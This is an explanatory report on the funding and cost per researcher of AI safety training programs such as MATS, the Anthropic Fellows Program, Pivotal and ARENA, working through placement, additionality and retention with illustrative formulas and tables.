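# The Cost of Producing a Productive Alignment Researcher

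## What does it mean to produce a productive alignment researcher, and how is the cost calculated?

The cost of producing a productive alignment researcher is the money and time it takes to add one person who does useful research on AI alignment and keeps doing it. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Most of it today is experiments on language models, with a smaller amount of mathematical theory. Its branches include scalable oversight (supervising a model on tasks whose results a person cannot easily check), mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally) and adversarial robustness (keeping a model well behaved when someone gives it inputs meant to break it).

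An alignment researcher is a person whose main work is research of this kind. Most of the available figures cover a wider, loosely defined group, usually called "AI safety researchers". According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, the AI company Anthropic offers its safety fellows all three of the topics above and also AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests of their own. OpenAI's description of its own fellowship lists ethics, privacy-preserving methods and severe misuse alongside robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Someone who spends five months on privacy is a safety researcher by OpenAI's list but would hardly count as an alignment researcher. The same program will therefore usually look cheaper per safety researcher than per alignment researcher, because fewer people meet the narrower definition.

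Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and at universities. There is no firm count of them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, including people who do no research. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, published in April 2026 by Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that run training programs, puts the field at "a few thousand researchers". The counts probably differ both because the field has grown very fast and because they define the field differently.

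### Who pays, and how much

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people and building the organizations around them) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The other donors are much smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists Longview Philanthropy at $60 million for 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million, though many of its entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice when one funder passes it through another.

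Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which pays for most of its training grants, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Only part of that went to training, since the team funds career advice, conferences, university groups and office space as well as fellowships and courses. In an example of a larger recent grant, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years for a research mentorship program called SPAR, support for student groups, workshops and a new incubator.

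AI companies also pay for training. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, compute support and mentors from OpenAI's staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Each fellow is expected to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

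Kairos and Constellation expect about twenty research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, which 80,000 Hours rounds to about 2,000. The estimate is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024, and it includes policy fellowships such as those of GovAI and IAPS. The fellowships also differ widely. SPAR is remote, and Kairos expects it to accept well over 500 people in its current round alone, while other fellowships provide housing, meals and a full-time stipend.

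Dividing $150 million by 2,000 gives $75,000, but this is a very poor estimate of the cost of producing a researcher. It is inflated by spending on many things besides fellowships and lowered by the omission of companies' spending and other donors' grants. The two numbers also come from different years. Finally, a fellow is not yet a researcher, and one who becomes a researcher might have done so without the fellowship.

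### What to count

A participant is anyone a training program admits, whatever they do afterwards. Fellowships usually call participants fellows or scholars. A placed researcher is a participant who takes up safety research work after the program. An additional researcher is a placed researcher who would not have entered the field without the program. A retained productive researcher is one who is still contributing at a set date, such as three years after training, and who by then produces research that others use and needs less supervision than a trainee.

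A program can get its number of participants from its admissions list, but counting how many it placed in jobs takes more work. Kairos went through all its historical program data, had an AI agent search for people now in full-time AI safety jobs, and checked each match by hand. It found around 80 people at organizations it considered core to the field. This number includes people in policy work, so it is not a count of alignment researchers. It also depends on Kairos's definition of a core organization. A program that accepted any job with "AI safety" in the title would report more placements from an identical cohort. The timing of the count also matters, because a one-year follow-up misses someone who takes a job fourteen months after a fellowship.

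A placed researcher is additional if they would not have been placed without the program, which no one can observe directly. Kairos argues that it is mainly responsible for a large fraction of its 80 placements. It cites surveys taken before and after its programs, and the many people who had dealt with no other organization in the field. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't measure how many of the placements were additional.

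These counts can differ widely. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time AI safety roles, including jobs outside research. 80,000 Hours then makes a deliberately modest assumption, that the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, and credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers. Dividing the same budget by 100 people instead of 7,000 raises the cost per head by a factor of 70, even before accounting for who stayed.

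Even that assumption needs careful reading. If a share *p*₁ of participants enter the field with the program and a share *p*₀ would have entered without it, the additional share among those placed is

$$a = 1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

In conversation, "ten percent more likely" can mean either a 10% relative increase or an increase of ten percentage points. A 10% relative increase means *p*₁ = 1.1 × *p*₀, so *a* is about 0.09 and about 91 of BlueDot's 1,000 placements are additional. If the courses instead raised each of the 7,000 people's chance of joining by ten percentage points, they would produce 700 additional careers.

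Adding up programs' results can also count the same researcher more than once. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual path for a researcher as BlueDot, then ARENA (a technical bootcamp), then SPAR, then MATS (a full-time fellowship), and then a junior research job. Someone who completes all four programs can appear as a placed researcher in each one's records, and the staff of each may sincerely believe their program made the difference. To find the cost of producing that person, a funder has to add the four programs' spending together. To find each program's cost per additional researcher, it has to divide the credit among them, and four separate surveys won't ensure that the shares sum to one.

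### The cost formula

Let *K* be a program's total spending and *N* the number of participants. Let *e* be the share of participants placed in safety research, *a* the additional share among those placed, and *r* the share of those additional researchers who are still doing productive work at the chosen date. Then

$$\text{cost per retained additional researcher} = \frac{K}{N \times e \times a \times r}$$

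In an example with invented numbers, a program spends $4 million on 100 participants, with *e* = 0.7, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8.

| Who counts | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | $40,000 |
| Placed researchers | 70 | $57,000 |
| Additional placed researchers | 35 | $114,000 |
| Additional researchers retained and productive | 28 | $143,000 |

Every row is a correct answer to some question, and the program could honestly report any of the first three as its "cost per researcher" in a press release, though the first would be a bit of a stretch.

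The shares multiply, so halving any one of them doubles the cost, and their uncertainties compound. For a program with poor records, a sensible person might defend values of *e* from 0.4 to 0.8, *a* from 0.2 to 0.7, and *r* from 0.6 to 0.9. At a fixed $40,000 per participant, a retained additional researcher then costs anywhere from about $79,000, with every share at the top of its range, to about $833,000, with every share at the bottom. The estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the budget is the same.

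The multiplication is only valid if each share refers to the group left over by the one before. Programs can easily break this rule without noticing, because they tend to measure retention among everyone they placed. The people who would have entered the field anyway are presumably more committed, and if they also stay longer, the whole group's retention rate overstates retention among the additional researchers. A higher *e* can also mean a lower *a*, because a selective program can reach a very high placement rate by admitting people who are already partly in the field, and these are the people it changes least. A high *e* on its own is therefore weak evidence of a low cost. A placed researcher who takes a job that someone equally good would have filled also adds less than one researcher to the field, even if the program completely changed that person's career.

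*r* must reflect whether people are productive as well as whether they are still in the field. A program that counts everyone still employed in the field after three years assumes that all of them have become productive. If a quarter of them have not, the true *r* in the example is 0.6 and the cost is $190,000.

The formula gives an average cost. A funder deciding whether to expand a program needs the marginal cost, which is the extra spending required for one more participant. Suppose the invented program has $1.5 million of fixed costs (staff, office, admissions) and spends $25,000 on each participant. Adding a 101st participant costs $25,000, and if the shares stay the same, one more retained additional researcher costs about $89,000, compared with the average of $143,000. Kairos says it originally built SPAR to have a low marginal cost per participant. There are reasons to doubt that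 the shares stay the same as a program admits more people.

### Cost per productive research-year

The productive research-year, one year of work by a productive researcher, is a better unit than headcount for comparing a ten-week fellowship with a PhD. A researcher who starts useful work within six months and stays for a decade is worth more than one who takes three years to start and leaves in the fifth, but a headcount taken in the fourth year would count them equally.

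Start a clock when training starts. Let *d* be the time to productivity: how long it takes until the person first does research at a productive researcher's level. Let *h* be yearly attrition, the rate at which people leave safety research, and let *T* be the horizon, the last date at which research still counts for the purpose at hand. If people leave at a steady rate, the chance that a placed researcher is still in the field at time *t* is exp(−*ht*). Productive work takes place only between *d* and *T*, so the expected amount of it is the area under that curve between the two dates:

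$$\int_d^T e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{e^{-hd} - e^{-hT}}{h}$$

(Running the risk of departure from the start of training instead of from placement is a small simplification. It matters little when training lasts a few months.)

For *d* = 1, *h* = 0.1 and *T* = 5, the result is about 2.98 years. Each additional placed researcher in the invented program costs $114,000, so each productive year costs about $38,000, excluding salary. Without attrition, the same person would supply four productive years at about $29,000 each.

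The results move a lot with the inputs, and they move together.

| Delay *d* (years) | Attrition *h* | Horizon *T* (years) | Productive years | Cost per productive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.37 | $21,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.98 | $38,000 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.25 | $51,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.12 | $54,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.64 | $70,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 | $147,000 |

A second year of delay raises the cost by about 40% with a five-year horizon and more than doubles it with a three-year horizon. So people who disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive also disagree about what a researcher costs, even when they accept all the same facts about training. This disagreement is relevant to funders such as Coefficient Giving, which writes that transformative AI may come within the next few years but that most of its work would also be worth doing on longer timelines.

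The calculation began from $114,000, the cost per additional placed researcher, because the $143,000 figure already includes retention. The retained share *r* and the attrition rate *h* describe the same departures, so using both counts them twice. Dividing $143,000 by 2.98 therefore gives $48,000 per productive year, which is 25% too high. *r* converts to *h* by the formula *h* = −ln(*r*)/*t*, so if 80% remain after three years, the yearly rate is about 0.074. Of the factors in *r*, only the share of people who never become productive may stay in the calculation, since *h* does not cover them. If included, it should have its own symbol.

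*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) and its companion pieces use a similar but more elaborate unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned the models to compare its own programs. One QARY is a year of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community, working now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. Research by other people, on other topics, or at other times counts for more or less according to weights the modeler chooses, with a deduction for the chance that the researcher leaves the profession.

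The Center for AI Safety calculates a program's benefit as the expected QARYs with the program minus the expected QARYs without it. This works better than an additional share, *a*, which sorts people into those who would have come anyway and those who wouldn't. Many people would have come anyway but a year later, and the subtraction counts roughly the year they gained, whereas a strict reading of *a* counts nothing for them.

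The model's results depend heavily on its weights, which are open to dispute. To weight for time, the Center for AI Safety treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, arguing that early entrants to a small subfield shape its direction. Applying that discount to the invented program cuts the 2.98 years to about 1.6 and raises the cost per year from $38,000 to about $70,000. The Center also notes the opposite view, that the best safety work may need more advanced models than exist yet, in which case the discount should be smaller or even negative. It says that its values for ability and relevance reflect its own outlook. Readers therefore need to know the weights to compare a cost per QARY with a cost per productive research-year.

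### Costs missing from the budget

So far *K* has been whatever the program spent. Several real costs usually fall on someone else.

Mentors' time is the most awkward of these costs to count. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and similar places, where they have full-time jobs. Suppose each of the 100 participants in the invented program takes three hours of a mentor's time a week for ten weeks. That makes 3,000 hours, or one and a half research-years at 2,000 hours a year. Divided among the 35 additional placed researchers, it is about 0.04 of a year each, against a gain of 2.98 years. But mentors are among the strongest researchers in the field. If an hour of their time is worth ten hours of the average productive researcher's, the figure rises to about 0.43 of a year, or a seventh of the gain. Paying mentors doesn't restore the hours they spend.

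Compute, the processor time used to run experiments, can cost as much as the people. MATS gives each fellow $8,000 a month for compute and a stipend of $5,000. Business Today reports that Anthropic's compute budget is roughly $15,000 a month per fellow, compared with a US stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. These programs publish their compute figures, but when fellows use a mentor's cluster or credits donated by a company, the cost may not be in the program's accounts. Credits are also hard to value, because the company's cost of serving a model differs from its list price. A program that limits compute can look cheap per participant. Kairos has decided to stop keeping such costs low at SPAR, which should raise SPAR's cost per participant but could raise or lower its cost per productive researcher.

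Participants also bear a cost in forgone wages. Kairos reports more people leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. An engineer on $180,000 a year who lives on a $5,000 monthly stipend gives up $10,000 a month, or about $23,000 over a ten-week fellowship, minus the value of any free housing and meals. Any unpaid months of study beforehand or job-hunting afterwards add to the loss. An undergraduate on summer break may lose almost nothing. Forgone pay is a cost to society but not to donors, so published estimates should make clear whether they include it.

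Applicants also spend time applying, which hardly anyone mentions. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its current round. If each took three hours, which is a guess, applicants spent 18,000 hours, or nine working years, and most of that time came from people who did not get in.

Then there is salary after training, which is larger than everything else. Anthropic's fellowship stipend would come to about $200,000 over a full year, so take that as an illustrative salary. A productive year in the invented program then costs $238,000, of which training makes up 16%. Even this is too low. If the program lasts three months and the researcher becomes productive after twelve, somebody pays nine months' salary in between, or $150,000, which is more than the $114,000 that the training cost. Spread over 2.98 productive years, it adds a further $50,000 to each. (The trainee's work in those nine months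 is presumably worth something, so $50,000 is an upper bound.)

Who pays that salary depends on the employer. When a trained researcher joins an AI company, the donors who funded the training pay nothing more. When the researcher joins a nonprofit, those donors may well pay the salary too. Coefficient Giving, for example, encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more compute, and its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Including salary can change the result of a comparison between training a student and hiring an experienced engineer, because the engineer's cost is nearly all salary and the usual figure for the student leaves it out.

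## What do mentored research fellowships cost per researcher?

A mentored research fellowship pays someone to spend about three months on a research project under the guidance of an experienced researcher. Selection takes several steps and can last months. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, asks applicants to fill in a general form and a separate section for each mentor they want to work with. Shortlisted applicants then do a video interview, a work task specific to the mentor and a personal interview. About 3% of applicants get in. Anthropic also checks references and holds technical assessments. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS program closed on January 18 and the program began in June, according to the schedule on Longterm Wiki, a site that keeps copies of AI safety pages and grant records.

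Programs match fellows with mentors in different ways. MATS lets mentors pick their own fellows. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. At LASR Labs in London, participants spend a week assessing a handful of possible projects and say which they prefer. LASR then puts them in teams of three or four under one supervisor. Most fellows then try to produce a paper. MATS and Pivotal also give each fellow a research manager. At Pivotal, the manager helps the fellow narrow the project, clear obstacles and plan a career.

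Some fellows get funding to continue after the main program. MATS offers extensions of six months or more. Pivotal offers up to six months for strong projects and reports accepting about 90% of extension applications in its last cohort. An extension can last more than twice as long as the fellowship, so a figure that covers only the fellowship may omit most of the cost of training those who stayed on.

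### MATS

MATS, which originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, describes itself as the largest AI safety research fellowship. In an appeal for donations on behalf of MATS, Ryan Kidd writes that each additional fellow costs $40,800. At the time, MATS supported 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand its summer and winter 2026 programs to 120 each. The 40 extra places would have cost about $1.6 million.

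Kidd gives no breakdown, but the terms of the summer 2026 program suggest one. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute over twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. If the $40,800 includes the full $27,000 for stipend and compute, $13,800 is left for everything else, or $1,150 a week. That is tight for Berkeley, where many of the fellows live, so MATS may expect them not to spend the full compute allowance.

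MATS has changed the terms twice since then. For autumn 2026, MATS shortened the program to ten weeks and roughly doubled the monthly compute budget, to $8,000, while keeping the stipend at $5,000 a month. For winter 2027, MATS went back to twelve weeks, raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and set the compute limit at $16,000 a month for technical fellows and $8,000 for the others. Over a whole program, to the nearest thousand dollars, this gives:

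| MATS cohort | Weeks | Stipend | Compute | Sum per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 | $18,000 | up to $22,000 | up to $40,000 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 | $18,000 | up to $44,000 | up to $62,000 |

A technical fellow in winter 2027 could cost more than $40,800 before housing and meals. With the same $13,800 for other items, the total would be about $76,000. Most of the increase is the compute allowance, so the actual cost will depend on how much fellows use. Donated credits have covered only a little of it so far. OpenAI's March 2026 gift of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access, which MATS values at $120,000, is a tenth of what 100 fellows could have spent under the summer 2026 terms. Kidd's figure is a fair guide to the marginal cost of a MATS fellow in mid-2026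 but is probably too low for 2027.

The average cost is harder to find, because MATS publishes the donations it receives but not its spending on each cohort. The largest 2025 item in MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a list of its donations by date, is $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July. If this is half of a two-year grant, the whole grant is about $23.6 million, which would fund 200 places a year at about $59,000 each. Subtracting Kidd's $40,800 leaves about $18,000 per place, which implies fixed costs of around $3.7 million a year.

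This average is rough. MATS lists amounts and dates but not purposes, so the money may also pay for extensions or growth. The number of places is also uncertain, since MATS moved to three programs a year with its autumn 2026 cohort. The same payment spread over 300 places a year comes to $39,000 each. That is below the marginal cost Kidd gives, so the payment could hardly cover an expanded year by itself.

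Counting every cash donation on the list gives a much higher figure. MATS received about $20.9 million in 2025, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. That is $104,000 for each of 200 fellows. The actual cost per fellow is probably lower, since a growing charity raises money before spending it, and MATS had received only $6.2 million in 2024.

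Even MATS's own donation list leaves out some of what donors paid for the program. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records two grants in mid-2024, totaling $3,382,029, that went directly to MATS for its sixth and seventh programs. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records a further $2,381,609 for the same two programs that went to another nonprofit, AI Safety Support. MATS's list omits this second sum, which is 41% of the combined total.

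Project extensions add to the average cost per fellow, unless the large 2025 grant already includes them. Good Ventures' page for one extension grant, *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*, lists $2,321,550 for the winter 2024–25 cohort. If that cohort had 100 fellows, the grant would add about $23,000 per fellow and raise the average from $59,000 to $82,000. The increase would be larger for a smaller cohort.

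Spreading the money over the whole cohort obscures the cost of an extension for each person who gets one. Longterm Wiki lists an October 2024 grant of $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research after MATS, or about $71,000 each. At that rate, the $2.32 million would pay for about 33 people. Each would cost $130,000 in total ($59,000 for the main program and $71,000 for the extension), compared with $59,000 for a fellow who left after three months. If the extended fellows are also the ones who become productive researchers, which seems likely but isn't certain, the average of $82,000 understates the cost of producing one.

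Some of this money buys research as well as training. MATS counts more than 150 papers by its fellows, with over 7,400 citations. If a funder would have paid a third of the program's cost for the papers alone, only the other two-thirds should count as the cost of training, and $59,000 falls to about $39,000. There is no obvious way to choose the share assigned to research, but it matters more as compute budgets grow, because a fellow who spends $44,000 on experiments is presumably doing it mainly for the results.

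Kidd reports that 80% of MATS's alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. Dividing the cost per fellow by 0.8 gives the cost per person working in the field. This raises the marginal cost from $40,800 to $51,000 and the average from $59,000 to $74,000. The average with extensions becomes $103,000.

These figures combine one group's costs with another group's outcomes. The alumni from before 2025 went through smaller and apparently cheaper programs. If the sixth and seventh programs had 150 to 200 fellows in total, the $5.8 million from Open Philanthropy comes to $29,000 to $38,000 per fellow, or $36,000 to $48,000 per placement at the same 80%, before adding other donors' money. Using the 2025 budget instead assumes that the newer fellows will find jobs just as often, which they may, but most have had less time to do so. Kidd's narrower wording is therefore safer than that of MATS's notice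 for summer 2026, which applies "about 80%" to its alumni in general, a group it puts at 446.

The 80% placement rate also includes jobs outside research. MATS now has seven tracks, among them policy and governance, founding and field-building, and biosecurity. If, for illustration, three-quarters of the people placed do research, the placement rate for researchers is 60% and the average cost rises from $74,000 to $98,000. The rate also includes people who would have entered the field anyway, and MATS's alumni surveys are a better guide to how long people stay.

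The figure of $74,000 per placement, however, counts someone who creates jobs for others as only one person. About 10% of the pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organizations or teams. One of these is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". For a funder who thinks that organizations like Apollo are the main return on MATS, cost per placement is a poor measure of the program's value.

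Mentors' opinions are a stricter test of ability than job titles. In MATS's winter 2023–24 program, mentors judged that 77% of the scholars they evaluated could achieve a paper at a top conference within the next year, but that only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. If the 41% still held for newer cohorts, $59,000 per fellow would mean $144,000 for each fellow who could get such an offer within a year. This forecast could be consistent with the 80% figure, which was counted later and covers many kinds of work. Someone whom no safety team would hire at the end of the program may become employable after an extension, a PhD or another fellowship, each of which adds to the cost.

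### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, so the trained researchers cost philanthropists almost nothing. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the 2026 stipend at a little over $65,000 for four months. Compute, at about $15,000 a month, adds $60,000, for a total of about $125,000 per fellow.

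That total leaves out benefits, other research expenses, mentors' hours, the shared offices in Berkeley and London, and the work of Constellation, which handles applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace. The $59,000 for a MATS fellow should already include housing, meals and staff. The cost gap between the two programs is therefore wider than the difference between $59,000 and $125,000.

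Anthropic planned the program's first cohort as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025 and aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals. It wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows received $2,100 a week and shared a budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for compute, human data and other research costs, according to the same announcement. Six months on those terms cost about $115,000 per fellow. Anthropic has since raised its monthly spending per fellow from about $19,000 to $31,000 but shortened the program by two months, so the total per fellow rose by only about 9%.

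In its notice for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. This is not a hiring rate, because some people turn offers down. Applications for the 2026 cohorts closed in January, so the previous cohorts were those of 2025, including the pilot on the older terms. At $115,000 per fellow, each offer cost up to $287,000.

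Anthropic's later notice, for the cohort starting in January 2027, does report hires, with over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joining Anthropic to work full time on AI safety. The share with papers fell as well, from over 80% who "produced papers" to over 65% who "have published work". These numbers don't show that the fellows got worse, because the wording of both measures changed and the newest fellows have had less time to publish or get hired. But we would expect numbers like these if the program had become a little less selective as it grew from a dozen people to more than 200.

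At $125,000 per fellow, a 35% hiring rate means about $357,000 per researcher hired by Anthropic. This overstates the cost per placed researcher because it leaves out fellows who took safety jobs elsewhere. Anthropic says it has supported "many more fellows" to work full time on safety at other organizations. Taken literally, this means more fellows went elsewhere than joined Anthropic, which would put the placement rate above 70% and the cost below $179,000, but Anthropic may have used the phrase loosely. Without a count of fellows hired elsewhere, the cost per placement could be anywhere from $125,000, if every fellow found a safety job, to $357,000, if only Anthropic hired any.

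The fellowship also works as a four-month trial for potential employees. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, and tells them that a strong performance may show they would fit in. Part of the $125,000 therefore replaces money Anthropic would otherwise spend on recruitment. A nonprofit fellowship that trains people for other employers doesn't save on recruitment in this way.

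The program now also covers subjects outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and the Anthropic Institute's track in economics and policy. A fellow who spends four months making training run faster and then joins Anthropic has had a good fellowship but does not increase the number of alignment researchers. The 35% refers to people hired for safety work, so it can't be assumed to hold for a cohort spread across all five tracks. Calculating the cost per safety researcher from 2027 on requires the number of fellows on the safety track and the share of them who took safety jobs.

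### Smaller fellowships

Several smaller programs cost far less per participant. In May 2025 the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative received $350,000 for a summer fellowship of up to 15 people, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — 2025 Summer Fellowship*. That is about $23,000 per fellow if the program filled every place.

Pivotal's costs were similar. Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records funding of about $395,608 for that year's 15 fellows, or about $26,000 each. Seven fellows worked on AI governance, six on technical AI safety and two on biosecurity. A funder who valued only the technical safety researchers would have paid about $66,000 for each.

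A later grant suggests a similar cost. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* lists a November 2024 grant of $836,507 for Pivotal's fellowship programs. Pivotal has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts, or about 18 per cohort. If the grant paid for two cohorts of that size, the cost was about $23,000 per fellow.

Pivotal's costs have probably risen since. For summer 2026, it offered a stipend of £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London. It also paid for travel, weekday meals and compute. At the same weekly rate, a six-month extension would add about £17,000 to the £6,000 stipend. The next cohort, starting in January 2027, will run for 15 weeks, up from nine, according to tobias h's announcement on the forum LessWrong.

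Pivotal lists many places its alumni have gone, including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic's fellowship and several PhD programs, but gives no placement rate. Someone who spent nine weeks at Pivotal in 2024 and four months in Anthropic's fellowship in 2026 would have cost around $151,000 in total. Short fellowships may cost little partly because they leave much of the training to later fellowships.

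ERA, a British program, has a larger published budget but a less certain number of fellows. Open Philanthropy gave it £1,876,458, or about $2.34 million, for two fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance (*ERA AI Fellowships 2025*). Assuming 30 fellows in each program, the cost would be $39,000 per fellow, including the conference. With 20 in each, it would be $59,000, the same as the MATS average.

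LASR Labs, by contrast, makes a clear claim about outcomes but gives only part of its cost. It says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its examples include OpenAI's dangerous capabilities team and the UK's AI Security Institute, but also Coefficient Giving, where the work is presumably grantmaking, and some alumni are doing safety research in PhD programs. The 90% is therefore not the share of alumni who took research jobs.

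LASR's thirteen-week stipend rose from £11,000 in summer 2026, according to LASR Labs, to £15,000 for winter 2027. At the exchange rate in ERA's grant, £15,000 is about $19,000. Food, flights, office space, supervisors and staff are extra, so the full cost per participant is higher and may well be twice that. LASR saves on supervision by assigning one supervisor to a team of three or four, which takes fewer senior hours per participant than giving each fellow a mentor.

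Both LASR and Pivotal use the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which also houses researchers from organizations such as Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy gave the office $1,647,005 in general support in 2025. If the fellowships pay less than full rent, the office's donors are covering part of the cost of each fellow, and figures like $26,000 are too low. Programs that rent their own space wouldn't get this subsidy, which may explain some of MATS's higher cost.

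### Costs side by side

The placement rates in the table are the programs' own claims. All except Anthropic's include work other than research, so for those programs the cost per placed researcher is higher than the figure in the last column. The MATS rows describe the same fellowship, with each row including more of its possible costs than the one before.

| Program and basis | Cost per participant | Claimed outcome | Cost per placement |
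|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, marginal cost in 2026 | $40,800 | 80% work on AI safety | $51,000 |
| MATS, average from one 2025 payment | $59,000 | same | $74,000 |
| MATS, average plus extensions | $82,000 | same | $103,000 |
| MATS, all 2025 cash donations | $104,000 | same | $131,000 |
| Anthropic, 2026 terms, without mentors or offices | $125,000 | over 35% joined Anthropic, others elsewhere | $125,000 to $357,000 |
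| ERA, 2025, assuming 60 fellows | $39,000 | no rate | unknown |
| Pivotal, 2024 | $26,000 | no rate | unknown |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, 2025 | $23,000 | no rate | unknown |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027, stipend only | over $19,000 | 90% work in AI safety or security | over $21,000 |

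## How much cheaper are short courses and volunteer-run programs?

Short courses and volunteer-run programs cost from a few hundred dollars to about $12,000 per participant, compared with $59,000 for the average MATS fellow. They are cheaper because they leave out most of what a fellowship pays for, which is months of stipend, compute and individual mentoring. Participants get an introduction to the field (BlueDot Impact), technical skills (ARENA) or a first research project with a team (AI Safety Camp). Few are ready for a research job when they finish. The cost per researcher therefore depends mostly on how many participants later become researchers, and on how many of those would have done so without the program.

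### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, is optional. Participants then spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what a language model can do and how it behaves), and finish with a small project of their own. They work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. ARENA covers travel and lodging but pays no stipend.

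Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records a grant to ARENA of £817,200. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* gives £845,790, or about $1.04 million, after a change in May 2025. Neither gives the number of cohorts, but ARENA calls its seventh course, in January and February 2026, "arguably the most successful of our 2025 grant period", so the grant probably paid for the fifth, sixth and seventh courses. These had 28, 27 and 29 participants, so the cost was about $12,300 per participant. If the grant covered only the fifth and sixth, the cost was $18,900 per participant.

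An earlier grant supports the lower number. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* lists about $318,000, or $11,400 per participant if the grant paid for one course of 28. Like LASR and Pivotal, ARENA uses the London Initiative for Safe AI's office, so the office's donors may be paying part of the cost. But some of ARENA's budget goes into writing a curriculum that other programs use for free.

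ARENA's outcomes are harder to pin down, because its reports rely on surveys taken on the last day of each course.

| | ARENA 6.0 (September 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (January 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants at the end | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| With a confirmed full-time safety job | 4 | none reported | 6 |
| In a hiring process, applying or planning to apply | 23 | 28 | 19 |

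At $12,300 per participant, the ARENA 6.0 cohort cost $83,000 for each of its four confirmed offers. This is a very poor measure of the course's effect, because the four include people who were going to "continue pursuing" safety work, and some may have been in the field already. ARENA states in a footnote that all six people with jobs in the 8.0 cohort had secured them before the course began. Counting them would give a placement rate of 23%, although the course had placed nobody yet. Two other participants were in hiring processes that had started because they were at ARENA, which is better evidence of an effect.

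The last day is also too early to count placements, because most participants were still applying and a safety job can take many months to find. ARENA's cost per placement would match MATS's $74,000 if one participant in six eventually took up safety work, and would be about $25,000 if half did. ARENA names employers such as Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, but we can't tell from a list of employers whether the rate is closer to one in six or one in two.

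In ARENA's 8.0 cohort, participants' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability and from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning. Self-ratings are weak evidence. Participants also thought they could have learned the material alone in about ten weeks, though one wrote that the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do it at all.

### TARA

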